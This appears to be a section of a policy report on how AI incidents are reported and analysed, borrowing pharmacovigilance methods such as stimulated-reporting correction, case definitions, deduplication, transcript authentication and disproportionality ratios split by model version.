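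For hosted systems, the most serious gap in reporting is the failures that the vendor finds first. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used software to classify 480 entries in the AI Incident Database. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had exposed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably misses many incidents that companies detect and resolve internally. If so, a vendor that finds its own faults and patches them quietly will look safer than it is, and researchers studying which faults recur will lack the cases where somebody knew the cause.

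### Publicity and lawsuits

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more harm. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists media attention, regulators' warnings and active monitoring projects among its causes.

In 2017 New Zealand's government drug-buying agency switched 45,000 people taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a different generic version. The agency and the medicines regulator considered the products pharmaceutically identical. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports of side effects rose from 6 a month before press coverage to about 25 a month around the time of three newspaper articles, and 79 a month during a series of television reports. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television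 coverage mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Reports of dizziness, which it didn't mention, also rose, from 0.2 a month to 7.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm come to feel it or start noticing ordinary symptoms. Some patients may also have had a genuine complaint for months and learned from television where to report it. A count of reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

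Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined reports on 100 drugs after FDA safety alerts, using sham alerts for comparison. Reporting rose by at least 1 percent after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. They concluded that alerts have little influence on most reporting to the FDA. A technical notice from a regulator may attract less attention than a distressed patient on the evening news, and stories about chatbots are usually more like the news story.

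A news story about an AI fault is likely to produce a cluster of reports about the same fault in the same product. If the system is hosted, readers can also open the chatbot and try to make it fail, and these tests may look like ordinary incidents once somebody posts the results. The vendor may have patched the fault within hours of the story, so that most of the reports arrive after the fault has gone. Slow reporting can also mean that a report describes a fault that no longer exists. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and its report in the AI Incident Database was 170 days, and an assistant might go through many versions in that time.

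Lawsuits can distort reporting even more. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis in which two FDA officials used an algorithm to identify reports connected with litigation. The algorithm flagged 65 percent of the 27,918 reports on metoclopramide, a stomach medicine. About 4 percent of the database's statistical warning signs appeared only when the officials removed such reports. The litigation reports had hidden these signs because analysts look for harms that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, and thousands of reports about one harm shrink the share of every other.

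Litigation can also exaggerate a signal. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death among people taking tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine. Across all reports, the odds that a report mentioned bone death were 158 times as high for this drug as for others. Lawyers had filed 84.5 percent of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, the odds were 6.3 times as high, a ratio most analysts would still want to investigate.

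Lawyers' advertisements may affect reporting less than one would guess. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020) analysed 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs. According to a lawyer's commentary, *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, the study found no significant link between reporting and the volume of advertising, but did find links with Google searches and FDA safety actions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the result on FDA alerts, and the question remains open.

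Lawsuits probably skew the record of chatbot failures towards deaths and severe injuries, cases in American courts, and companies rich enough to be worth suing. Their advantage over most news reports is that a court can order the vendor to produce its records of the conversation.

### Faked, staged and mistaken reports

Anyone can fake a chatbot's answer by editing the text of a web page in the browser and taking a screenshot. Google faced this problem in May 2024, soon after it launched AI Overviews in the United States. Some of the absurd answers that people shared were real, including advice to put glue on pizza, but others were fake. *The New York Times* had to correct an article that mentioned a fake answer recommending a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote at the end of the month that AI Overviews had never given the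 answers shown in widely shared screenshots about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Readers had no good way to check this. Google had been removing genuine bad answers during the same days, so failing to reproduce an answer did not show that the screenshot was fake.

Image generators now let people fabricate other evidence. In an April 2026 case from Atherton's roundup, an apparently AI-generated picture reportedly misled South Korean authorities searching for an escaped wolf.

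A staged report shows a real answer but leaves out the instructions that led to it. For example, somebody tells the assistant to play a reckless doctor, asks about a child's medicine, and crops the image to show only the last exchange. Even a screenshot of the whole conversation can be just as misleading, because many assistants let users save standing instructions in their settings, where the screenshot may not show them. Staging can be honest, as when researchers do it to find weaknesses. The three safety tests among the database's self-harm entries are worth knowing about, but they shouldn't be counted as three people who came to harm.

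Many false reports involve no deceit. A user may blame the wrong model after a silent switch like the one in Codex, or believe one AI system's wrong answer about another's work. In March 2026, according to Atherton's list, Grok reportedly identified a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. A viewer who believed Grok could have reported the video in good faith as an AI-generated forgery, although the only AI failure would have been Grok's misidentification.

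### Machine-written reports

Language models have made false reports easy to write. The best-documented damage is in software security, where some projects pay a reward, or bounty, to people who find flaws. curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had offered bounties since April 2019. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme would end on the last day of the month. He described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

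The cause was indeed the volume of worthless machine-written reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. He used a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. According to a news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A rule against AI would therefore have excluded useful reports too.

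Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, points out that an AI filter used to screen the reports may discard a genuine one, and that the model doing the checking may be the same one that invented the flaw. Bachmeyer adds that many projects now throw machine-written reports away without replying.

The curl developers could test each claim against the exact version it described, because their code is public and old versions remain available, but they still couldn't keep up. An investigator of a hosted AI system can't check claims this way. A public reporting scheme for AI incidents would face a similar volume of reports with weaker means of checking them, and any money attached to a report, such as compensation, would increase that volume.

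### Ways to authenticate a transcript

Some chatbots let users publish a conversation as a link on the vendor's site. The link shows that the vendor's server holds the conversation, which rules out a doctored image. The shared page may leave out the user's saved instructions and normally leaves out the system prompt. The user or the vendor can delete it.

Checking the vendor's logs can reveal much more. The reporter supplies the time and some identifier for the conversation, and the vendor retrieves its record, perhaps with the settings and version that produced the answer. This works only while the vendor keeps the logs. It also relies on the vendor to search honestly for evidence against itself, unless an outside auditor does it.

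Signed outputs would reduce that dependence. The vendor would use a secret key to compute a short code, called a digital signature, from the question, the answer, the time and a version label. Anyone could check the signature with a matching public key, and the check would fail if even one character had been changed. A vendor couldn't easily disown an answer it had signed, even after a patch. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, or users could still leave out the earlier messages that set up the answer. The vendor would also have to sign every answer when it was given, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Even then, the signature wouldn't prove that the version label was correct.

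A user can also prove, without the vendor's help, what a server sent. Browsers and servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which assures the user that an answer came from the vendor. A saved recording doesn't prove this to anybody else, because the user's computer and the server share the same secret keys, and the user could have made up an answer and encrypted it the same way. TLSNotary, an open-source project, addresses this by involving a notary during the conversation. The user's keys are split between the user's computer and the notary, so neither can forge the server's messages alone. The notary can vouch for the exchange without reading it, and the user can redact private passages before showing it to anyone. The redactions show as gaps, but a gap could contain the set-up.

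| Method | What it proves | Whom to trust | Available after the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | The vendor's site holds this conversation | The vendor | Yes, until someone deletes it |
| Log lookup | The vendor recorded this exchange, perhaps with its version | The vendor, or an auditor with access | Yes, while the logs exist |
| Signed output | The vendor's key signed this text | The vendor, to protect the key and label the version truthfully | Only if the vendor signed it at the time |
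| Server proof | The vendor's server sent this text | The notary, not to collude with the user | Only if the notary took part at the time |

Most people won't arrange for a notary before asking an AI system an everyday question, so their realistic option is to create a shared link straight away. Identifying the version as well would require a log lookup or a signed output with a truthful version label.

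### When the vendor may have patched the fault

If a screenshot has no such support, an investigator can only check it by repeating the question, and patching makes that test much weaker. Suppose a report describes a failure that occurs in 1 of every 200 answers, and the investigator considers the report equally likely to be true or fake. They ask the same question 600 times and see nothing wrong. If the system has not changed, a real failure would have had a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, so the clean result reduces the probability that the report is true from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

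If there is an even chance that the vendor would have patched a real failure before the test, a true report would lead to a clean result about 52 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05). A clean result then lowers the probability that the report is true only from 50 to 34 percent. If the investigator is 90 percent sure that the vendor would have patched a real failure, the probability falls only to 47.5 percent.

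Unannounced patches hurt honest reporters because a true report that no longer reproduces looks like an invention. They also help people who fake reports, since "they must have fixed it" is a plausible explanation for any failed attempt to reproduce the failure. Vendors can suffer too, because a company that often patches without telling anyone can't disprove a false accusation by inviting people to test the system. If the company could show that nothing affecting the answer had changed between the screenshot and the test, the 600 clean answers would count fully as evidence against the accusation.

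## What a usable case report must contain

Suppose one of the thirty parents writes to a regulator that a chatbot told them the wrong dose for their daughter last week. The complaint may well be true, but nobody can check it until the parent says which chatbot it was, what they asked, what it answered and whether the child fell ill. Drug regulators often receive vague complaints and have a routine for turning them into case reports. Much of that routine would work for AI. The hardest part to copy is identifying the product, which drug regulators also struggle with when a medicine changes but keeps its name.

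### From complaint to case report

Staff who receive a drug safety report first check it for four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. In the United States, a drug company that has all four must prepare a report for the FDA, according to FDA officials Ball and Dal Pan (2022) in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*. The patient can stay anonymous. Under European rules, initials, a date of birth, a sex or an age is enough, according to *Skin Toxicities Associated with Botulin Toxin Injection for Aesthetic Procedures*. The details only need to show that the report concerns a particular person. For AI, the patient requirement would also have to cover people who could have been harmed, or it would exclude every near miss.

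Next, staff code the event. If three reporters write "threw up", "was sick" and "emesis", a coder files all three under "vomiting" in MedDRA, the medical dictionary that drug regulators share. Without this step, a search for vomiting would miss many cases. The coder also keeps the reporter's account, because it often contains details that the coded fields lack.

MedDRA could describe what happened to the child, but it has no terms for what the assistant did. The assistant might have misread the child's weight, ignored the strength of the medicine or made an arithmetic mistake, and each fault would need a different repair. Researchers have proposed several classifications of AI failures and harms, and the AI Incident Database hosts some of them, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst therefore can't simply retrieve every report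 of a wrong dose.

A code records what the reporter said happened. Analysts decide whether it did happen by using a case definition, a set of criteria fixed in advance. The Brighton Collaboration, a network of vaccine-safety researchers, publishes definitions with levels of certainty. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the most certain level in its 2007 definition requires a major skin sign, such as widespread hives, and a major breathing or circulation sign, such as measured low blood pressure. Weaker combinations qualify for lower levels. A report that contains little beyond the word "anaphylaxis" goes into a separate category for insufficient evidence. The levels rate the evidence for the diagnosis, not how ill the patient was or whether the vaccine was responsible.

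A definition of the dosage fault could require a stated dose above the label's maximum for the child's weight. A case would be rated at the highest level if the vendor's records confirmed the whole conversation, at a lower level if the parent had a screenshot of the final answer, and as insufficient if the parent only remembered the answer. Analysts could then check whether a pattern in all the reports also appears in the best-supported ones.

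Staff also go back to the reporter for missing information. They would ask the parent for the child's weight, the amount given, the symptoms and the strength printed on the bottle. The strength is essential because liquid medicines come in different concentrations, so 5 ml could be a correct dose from one bottle and a double dose from another.

Many drug reports remain incomplete even after follow-up. A regional unit in Portugal received 425 reports between January 2017 and October 2019. According to *Quality of Spontaneous Reports of Adverse Drug Reactions*, 95 were well documented and 175 were poorly documented, and reports of serious reactions were more likely than others to be incomplete. Delay is more likely to lose evidence when the report concerns a hosted AI system. A patient's medical notes will usually still exist after a month, but by then the user may have deleted the conversation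 and the vendor may have replaced the version. Staff should therefore ask for the conversation in their first message.

### Finding duplicates

A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction, which can make one case look like three. FDA reviewers have mostly looked for these duplicates by hand. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that helps them by comparing clinical details from the reports' narratives as well as the coded fields. Reviewers accepted it more readily than software that judged whether a drug had caused a reaction, partly because they could easily check the pairs it suggested.

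One common way to score two records is to compare them field by field. For each field, the software divides the chance of seeing the result if the records are duplicates by the chance of seeing it if they are unrelated. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Field | Comparison | Chance if duplicates | Chance if unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Both female | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
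| Date of birth | Same | 90% | 0.005% | 18,000 |
| Drug | Same | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Reaction | Both rash | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Date of onset | Different | 20% | About 100% | 0.2 |

If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply to about 10.4 million. The match is still uncertain, because almost any two records picked at random from a large database will be unrelated. If one pair in a million is a true duplicate, the odds for this pair are about 10.4 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. The birth date raises the ratio most, because two strangers rarely share one. If either record lacked it, the combined ratio would drop to about 580 and the odds would be roughly 1,700 to 1 against a match, even if both records described the same woman.

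Chatbot reports need different fields, including an identifier for the conversation. Thirty parents who type nearly the same question may get nearly the same answer, so matching text is weak evidence that two reports describe one event. If software merged all thirty reports, the fault would look trivial. But a hundred people might also submit one viral screenshot, and counting each submission would add ninety-nine incidents that never happened. A conversation identifier would let staff tell these situations apart. Without one, they would have to rely on the exact time and details about the child.

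### Brand names and batch numbers

A batch of a biological medicine is the closest medical equivalent to a version of an AI system. Manufacturers make these medicines from living cells or organisms, so batches of the same product vary slightly, and a change in the manufacturing process can alter the product in ways that affect patients. Several companies may also sell similar products under one generic name. A useful report therefore gives the brand name to identify the manufacturer's product and the batch number to identify the production run.

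Reports usually name the product but omit the batch number. *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues, 2019) examined European reports from January 2011 to June 2016, which listed 52,591 biological medicines as suspected causes of adverse reactions. The product was identifiable for 96.7 percent of these and the batch for only 20.5 percent. Batch figures ranged from 1.8 percent for a fertility hormone to 69.3 percent for immunoglobulins, which are antibodies from donated blood. An earlier study of the same database found batch numbers for 21.1 percent in 2004 to 2010, so batch reporting had not improved.

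*The UK BIO‑TRAC Study* (Klein, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) found lower rates among reports that British patients and health professionals sent electronically between 2009 and September 2017. Only 38 percent had an identifiable brand name and 15 percent had a batch number. The study excluded reports from drug companies, while Vermeer and colleagues included them, which may explain part of the difference in how often brand names were identifiable.

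Delay made batch numbers much harder to recover. They appeared in 54 percent of the British reports when the reaction began within a day of treatment, but in fewer than 3 percent when it began more than a year later. Patients named the brand in 76 percent of their reports and hospital doctors in 25 percent of theirs, perhaps because patients were more likely to have the box in front of them. Record-keeping at the time of treatment also seems to help. Batch numbers were more common for medicines that had to be prepared before use (26 percent) than for ready-to-use ones (8 percent), and manufacturing standards recommend writing down the batch during preparation.

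EU rules that Britain adopted in 2012 were meant to improve this, but Klein and colleagues found no marked or lasting effect. Many hospitals still copied batch numbers by hand, and the standard barcodes didn't contain them. A duty to report an identifier achieves little if nobody recorded it when the patient took the medicine. Chatbot users are worse off than the doctors in these studies because they often have no version number to copy.

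### Two medicines that changed

Eprex is a brand of epoetin, a manufactured hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Many kidney patients take it for anaemia. It used to contain human albumin, a blood protein that kept the drug stable. In 1998 the drug's maker, Johnson & Johnson, replaced the albumin with a chemical called polysorbate 80 in the product it sold outside the United States, but kept the name. European regulators were worried that blood products could transmit the human form of mad cow disease.

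Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the marrow almost stops making red cells, because their immune systems had produced antibodies that attacked both the drug and their natural hormone. In 2002 Nicole Casadevall and colleagues described 13 such patients. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, counted 175 cases for Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, compared with 11 for NeoRecormon and 5 for Epogen, two other brands of epoetin. They estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin and 6 for Eprex with albumin.

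Brand names in the reports linked the cases to Eprex, and dates linked them to the new formulation. If the reports had named only "epoetin", the cases would have looked like a rare hazard of every brand. The route mattered too, because the patients had mostly injected the drug under the skin. Researchers suspected, among other explanations, that polysorbate drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes, but they never fully settled the cause. The product details in the reports were still good enough to act on. The company changed the stoppers, regulators moved kidney patients to injections into a vein, and the rate of new cases fell by more than 80 percent.

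The French case of Levothyrox, a thyroid hormone, was much harder to interpret. In late March 2017 its maker, Merck, introduced a new formula after the French medicines agency had asked for a more stable product. The active ingredient stayed the same, but mannitol and citric acid replaced lactose. Many patients didn't know about the change. That summer people complained of tiredness, headaches, dizziness and hair loss, the news covered the story heavily, and hundreds of thousands signed a petition. By the end of November the agency had received reports about some 17,000 patients, roughly 0.75 percent of those taking the new formula.

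Publicity clearly encouraged reporting, as it had with venlafaxine in New Zealand, but the complaints could still have been real, because small changes in thyroid dose can cause symptoms. Merck's trial in 204 healthy volunteers had found the two formulas equivalent on average. A 2019 reanalysis by researchers in Toulouse found that more than half of the individual volunteers fell outside the accepted range. Critics replied that each volunteer had taken each formula only once, so ordinary variation between doses could produce the same result. A national study of about two million patients found no rise in deaths or hospital admissions after the switch, though visits to doctors increased slightly.

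None of this settles whether the new formula made a particular patient ill. To judge that, investigators would need the report to give the date of the switch, thyroid blood tests from before and after it, and the date when the patient first heard about the problem. Symptoms and an abnormal test that preceded the publicity are stronger evidence than symptoms that began during it. A form for reporting AI incidents should also ask when the reporter first heard that other people had experienced the failure. This question would add only one line to the form and would help investigators judge how much of a surge in reports came from news coverage.

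### AI devices in the US database

The FDA already receives reports about AI in medical devices through MAUDE, its database of device reports from manufacturers, hospitals and the public. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged that 108, or 25.2 percent, described a problem that might involve the AI. Another 148, or 34.5 percent, contained too little information for expert readers to tell whether the AI might be involved.

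In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced 82 percent of 266 safety events to problems with the data that went into the device, such as poor images. Only 7 percent involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as the rest. If report forms covered only errors in the model, investigators could miss both patterns.

The FDA's reporting form has boxes for a device's model, serial and lot numbers and its unique identifier, but no separate box for the software version. For some stand-alone software, the identifier includes the version. Otherwise the reporter has to remember to put the version in the narrative, so analysts can't rely on finding it. This gap would matter far more for a chatbot than for a device whose maker releases updates at known times.

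### The fields an AI report needs

An AI case report should give the time of the answer to the minute, with the time zone. OpenAI was partway through rolling back GPT-4o on 29 April 2025, so the date alone would not have identified the model behind an answer that day. The report should also name the product and the access route (website, phone app, another company's service or direct connection). Like the injection route for Eprex, the access route can isolate the cause. The Claude Code faults, for example, did not affect customers who connected their own software directly to the models.

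A case report should include a version identifier that covers the whole configuration, not only the model. It should also include the complete conversation, with uploaded files and any answers the user discarded. If a user generated 200 answers and reported only the worst, the investigator needs to know about the other 199.

A case report must include the assistant's settings and memory, because they can change an answer without appearing in the conversation. Suppose a parent once told the assistant that their son weighed 30 kg, and it later used that weight to calculate a dose of medicine for his younger sister. An investigator who repeats the question from a new account will get a different dose and may wrongly conclude that the vendor has patched the fault. Tool outputs can also change an answer, so anyone investigating Grok 4's "MechaHitler" answers would need the search results as well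 as the prompt.

The harm section should separate what the assistant wrote from what the person did next and what happened to them. The report also needs some evidence that it is authentic, such as a shared link or a match in the vendor's logs.

Existing templates cover the harm better than the system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal, which keeps 29 of 88 possible criteria collected from four sources, including a news-based incident database and a portal for product recalls. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version share one optional text box, and the incident's date and the steps to reproduce it are also optional. A reporter could therefore complete every mandatory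 field without identifying the product.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require companies to submit system cards, model cards and datasheets, which describe a system, its model and its training data. These documents would help an investigator understand how a vendor built the product, but a card written at launch doesn't show which filter was running when a later incident occurred. The proposal also suggests a shorter form for the public, with a description of the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

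The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 comes closest to what reports on hosted systems need. It requires a model name and version, links follow-up reports to the first one, and lets reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The version field has no such option, although members of the public often won't know the version. The template also requires an end date or a statement that it is unknown, and defines the end as the return to normal functioning. After an undisclosed change, the vendor may be the only one who knows when that happened.

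| Field | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the minute | Optional date | Start and end dates | Start, detection and end dates | User or vendor |
| Product and access route | Optional name; no route | System documents; no route | Model name required; deployment details optional | User |
| Version identifier | Optional | No separate field | Model version required | Vendor, unless it shows users a code |
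| Full conversation | Possible as supporting material | No field | No field | User or vendor |
| Settings and memory | No field | No field | No field for user settings or memory | User in part; vendor in full |
| Tools used | No field | No field | Optional | Vendor; sometimes user |
| Harm | Required | Included | Required | Affected person, doctor or witness |
| Evidence of authenticity | Possible as supporting material | No field | No field | User or vendor |

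Only the vendor can reliably supply the exact weights, the hidden system prompt, the filters that acted on the message, the model the router chose and any experiment the account was part of. If these fields were compulsory for the public, people would guess or leave them blank. A better form would ask users for the time, access route and conversation identifier, and the vendor would look up the rest in its logs.

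A report button inside the product could record most of this automatically, which would avoid the hand-copying that loses batch numbers in hospitals. It would also let the vendor see the evidence first and patch the fault before a regulator heard about it. The button should therefore give the user a copy of the record, including a version code, to send elsewhere. The parent would then have to add only the child's age and weight, the strength of the medicine, how much they gave and what happened.

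## Finding signals in report counts

Once a regulator has usable case reports, it has to decide whether thirty complaints about one assistant are a lot. A popular assistant attracts more complaints of every kind than an obscure one, and the regulator usually doesn't know how many people asked either of them about medicines. Drug regulators have the same problem and usually address it with disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the same share for other products. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, trace the idea to the 1970s and its routine use to the late 1990s.

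The method uses only counts of reports, so a regulator could apply it to AI systems now. Problems arise when the product changes during the period the counts cover.

### From four counts to a ratio

Suppose, in the invented dosage example, that a public database receives 1,000 reports about the assistant in one month, and 30 of them describe a wrong dose. In the same month it receives 9,000 reports about other AI systems, and 90 of those describe a wrong dose.

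| | Wrong-dose reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other AI systems | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the assistant's share of wrong-dose reports by the other systems' share:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it sets the wrong-dose reports against the remaining reports and leaves out the total:

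ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 / 970) ÷ (90 / 8,910) ≈ 3.06

The two ratios are nearly equal when the harm makes up a small share of the reports, as it does here. If it made up half of one product's reports and a quarter of the other products' reports, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

A third measure, the information component (IC), compares the number of reports with the number expected if the assistant were typical. Wrong doses account for 120 of the 10,000 reports in the database, or 1.2 percent, so a typical product with 1,000 reports would have 12 of them. The assistant has 30, which is 2.5 times as many. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.32. An IC of 0 means the count matches the expectation, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

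All of these ratios are unreliable when counts are small. If chance alone would produce 0.1 reports of some harm and one report arrives, the observed count is ten times the expected count, but one report is weak evidence. Analysts therefore usually shrink the IC, which means pulling it towards 0 when there is little data. A common formula, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* applies to a group of diabetes drugs, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. One report against 0.1 expected then becomes 1.5 against 0.6, and the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. A hundred reports against 10 expected become 100.5 against 10.5, and the ratio falls only from 10 to 9.6. The lower end of the IC's 95 percent interval, calculated with a formula from the same paper, is far below 0 for the single report (−2.5) and far above 0 for the hundred (2.9).

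The table below gives the usual thresholds, as listed in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. The chi-square statistic measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if product and harm were unrelated.

| Measure | Usual threshold | The assistant's result |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.0, with a chi-square of 28.7 |
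| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, and at least 3 reports | 3.06, with a lower limit of 2.0 |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.29 after shrinkage, with a lower limit of 0.68 |

The assistant comfortably passes all of these cut-offs. They are conventions, and some analysts require five reports instead of three. A result that passes is only a statistical alert until someone reads the reports and judges that they amount to a signal.

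### Neither incidence nor cause

A PRR also depends on everything else that people complain about, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the assistant gives wrong doses three times as often as its rivals. Suppose the vendor raises its price, and 1,000 customers complain to the same database. The assistant now has 30 wrong-dose reports among 2,000, and its PRR drops to 1.5, below the usual threshold, although its answers are as dangerous as before. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FDA makes users of its new public dashboard accept, before they see the data, that the reports cannot establish causation or rates of incidence.

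Researchers have checked how well these ratios track real risks, with mixed results. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* cites comparisons with proper studies in which the correlation was weak to moderate, even for fairly predictable reactions. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a more encouraging comparison of 15 drug-reaction pairs, but the researchers chose pairs for which European regulators already had good evidence, which made agreement more likely.

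A high ratio may also have a cause other than the product. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination in the World Health Organization's database, where 11 were expected. The vaccine mostly goes to small children, who are also the people in whom doctors notice stunted growth. Among children between 28 days and two years old, there were 34 reports against 31 expected, so the excess almost disappeared. Similarly, an assistant popular with parents would collect more reports about children's doses simply because it answers more questions about them. A fairer comparison would use only reports about medical questions.

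The way reports are coded can also hide a signal. For one cancer therapy, Fusaroli and colleagues found 3 reports under the term "respiratory tract infection", against an expected 2. When they counted every kind of infection, they found 659 reports, against an expected 304. Reports of a chatbot giving wrong doses might be filed under "medical misinformation", "arithmetic error" or "harm to a child", and an analyst who searched for only one of these could miss the excess.

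A low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe, either. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight, fewer than the expected 37. The centre that runs the database still declared a signal in 2009, based on 16 detailed reports from eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. A few good case reports can outweigh a low ratio, so it would be a mistake for an AI regulator to read only the reports that its software had flagged.

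### Why counts must be split by version

So far we have treated the assistant as one product for the whole month. Suppose instead that the vendor installed its filter about a week in, and that only 250 of the 1,000 reports concern answers given before then, including all 30 wrong-dose reports. Wrong-dose reports make up 1 percent of other systems' reports throughout the month.

| Period | Wrong-dose reports | All reports on the assistant | Share | PRR |
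|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 30 | 250 | 12% | 12 |
| Rest of the month | 0 | 750 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole month | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 3 |
| Whole quarter | 30 | 4,000 | 0.75% | 0.75 |

The faulty version had a PRR of 12. When reports are pooled over the month, the PRR falls to 3, and over a quarter in which the assistant collects 4,000 reports, it falls to 0.75. The alert disappears once the total passes 1,500 reports. By the end of the quarter the assistant looks slightly safer than its rivals, so a regulator that screens its database every three months would miss the fault. All 30 complaints are still in the database, but they are mixed with thousands of complaints about versions that didn't have the fault.

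Dilution can also hide a fault that is still active. Suppose 50,000 reports about an assistant have accumulated over two years, 1 percent of them about wrong doses. An update then introduces a fault that causes more wrong doses, and 30 of the next 250 reports, or 12 percent, are about them. The overall share rises only from 1 percent to 1.05 percent.

Analysts therefore need to count reports separately for each version, much as the investigators of Eprex separated the formulation with albumin from the one without it. They also need to sort reports by when the assistant gave the answer, because the arrival date can be misleading. If 15 of the 30 parents write in after the patch, sorting by arrival date gives a PRR of 6.4 for the faulty version and about 2 for the patched one, even though the patched version gave none of those answers.

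If a vendor changes its system every few days, splitting reports by version leaves analysts with many small tables, which seldom produce alerts. Two wrong-dose reports among a version's first 20 would give a PRR of 10 and still fail every threshold above. Pooling versions that differ only in parts unrelated to the harm, such as an image tool, would help, but this requires knowing what each update changed. The zero after the patch also needs careful interpretation, since a narrow fix could produce it as easily as a general one.

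### Masking

Because each product's share is measured against the other products' shares, a large number of reports about one product can hide a problem in another, an effect pharmacovigilance specialists call masking.

Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43 percent of the reports of it in the World Health Organization's database. In 2003 there were 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine. The statin reports had raised the expected number to 23. With the statin reports removed, there were 14 reports against an expected 6. This excess would have been visible in 2003, but with the statin reports included it did not appear until 2010.

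The same thing could easily happen to the dosage reports. If a rival assistant became notorious for bad medical advice and drew 360 extra wrong-dose reports, the comparison share would rise from 1 percent to 4.8 percent. The first assistant's PRR for the month would fall from 3 to 0.62, even though its own reports had not changed.

The standard remedy for masking is to remove the dominant product and recalculate. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) found that this revealed 974 further statistical alerts in the EU's database, some of them for true reactions. It also concluded that serious masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects harms that people seldom report. Maignen and Hauben later reported that software can detect masking automatically, but that nobody had fully assessed how many true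 signals this would add or how much time it would save.

Even if masking is rare overall, it can be severe for a single harm. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* tested 34 drugs with no plausible connection to bone death, such as antihistamines and statins. Their reporting odds ratios should have been scattered around 1. All 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because a few other drugs had supplied so many of the reports. Removing those dominant drugs multiplied the remaining estimates by about 2.35. Since 0.16 × 2.35 is only 0.38, the correction probably left much of the distortion in place.

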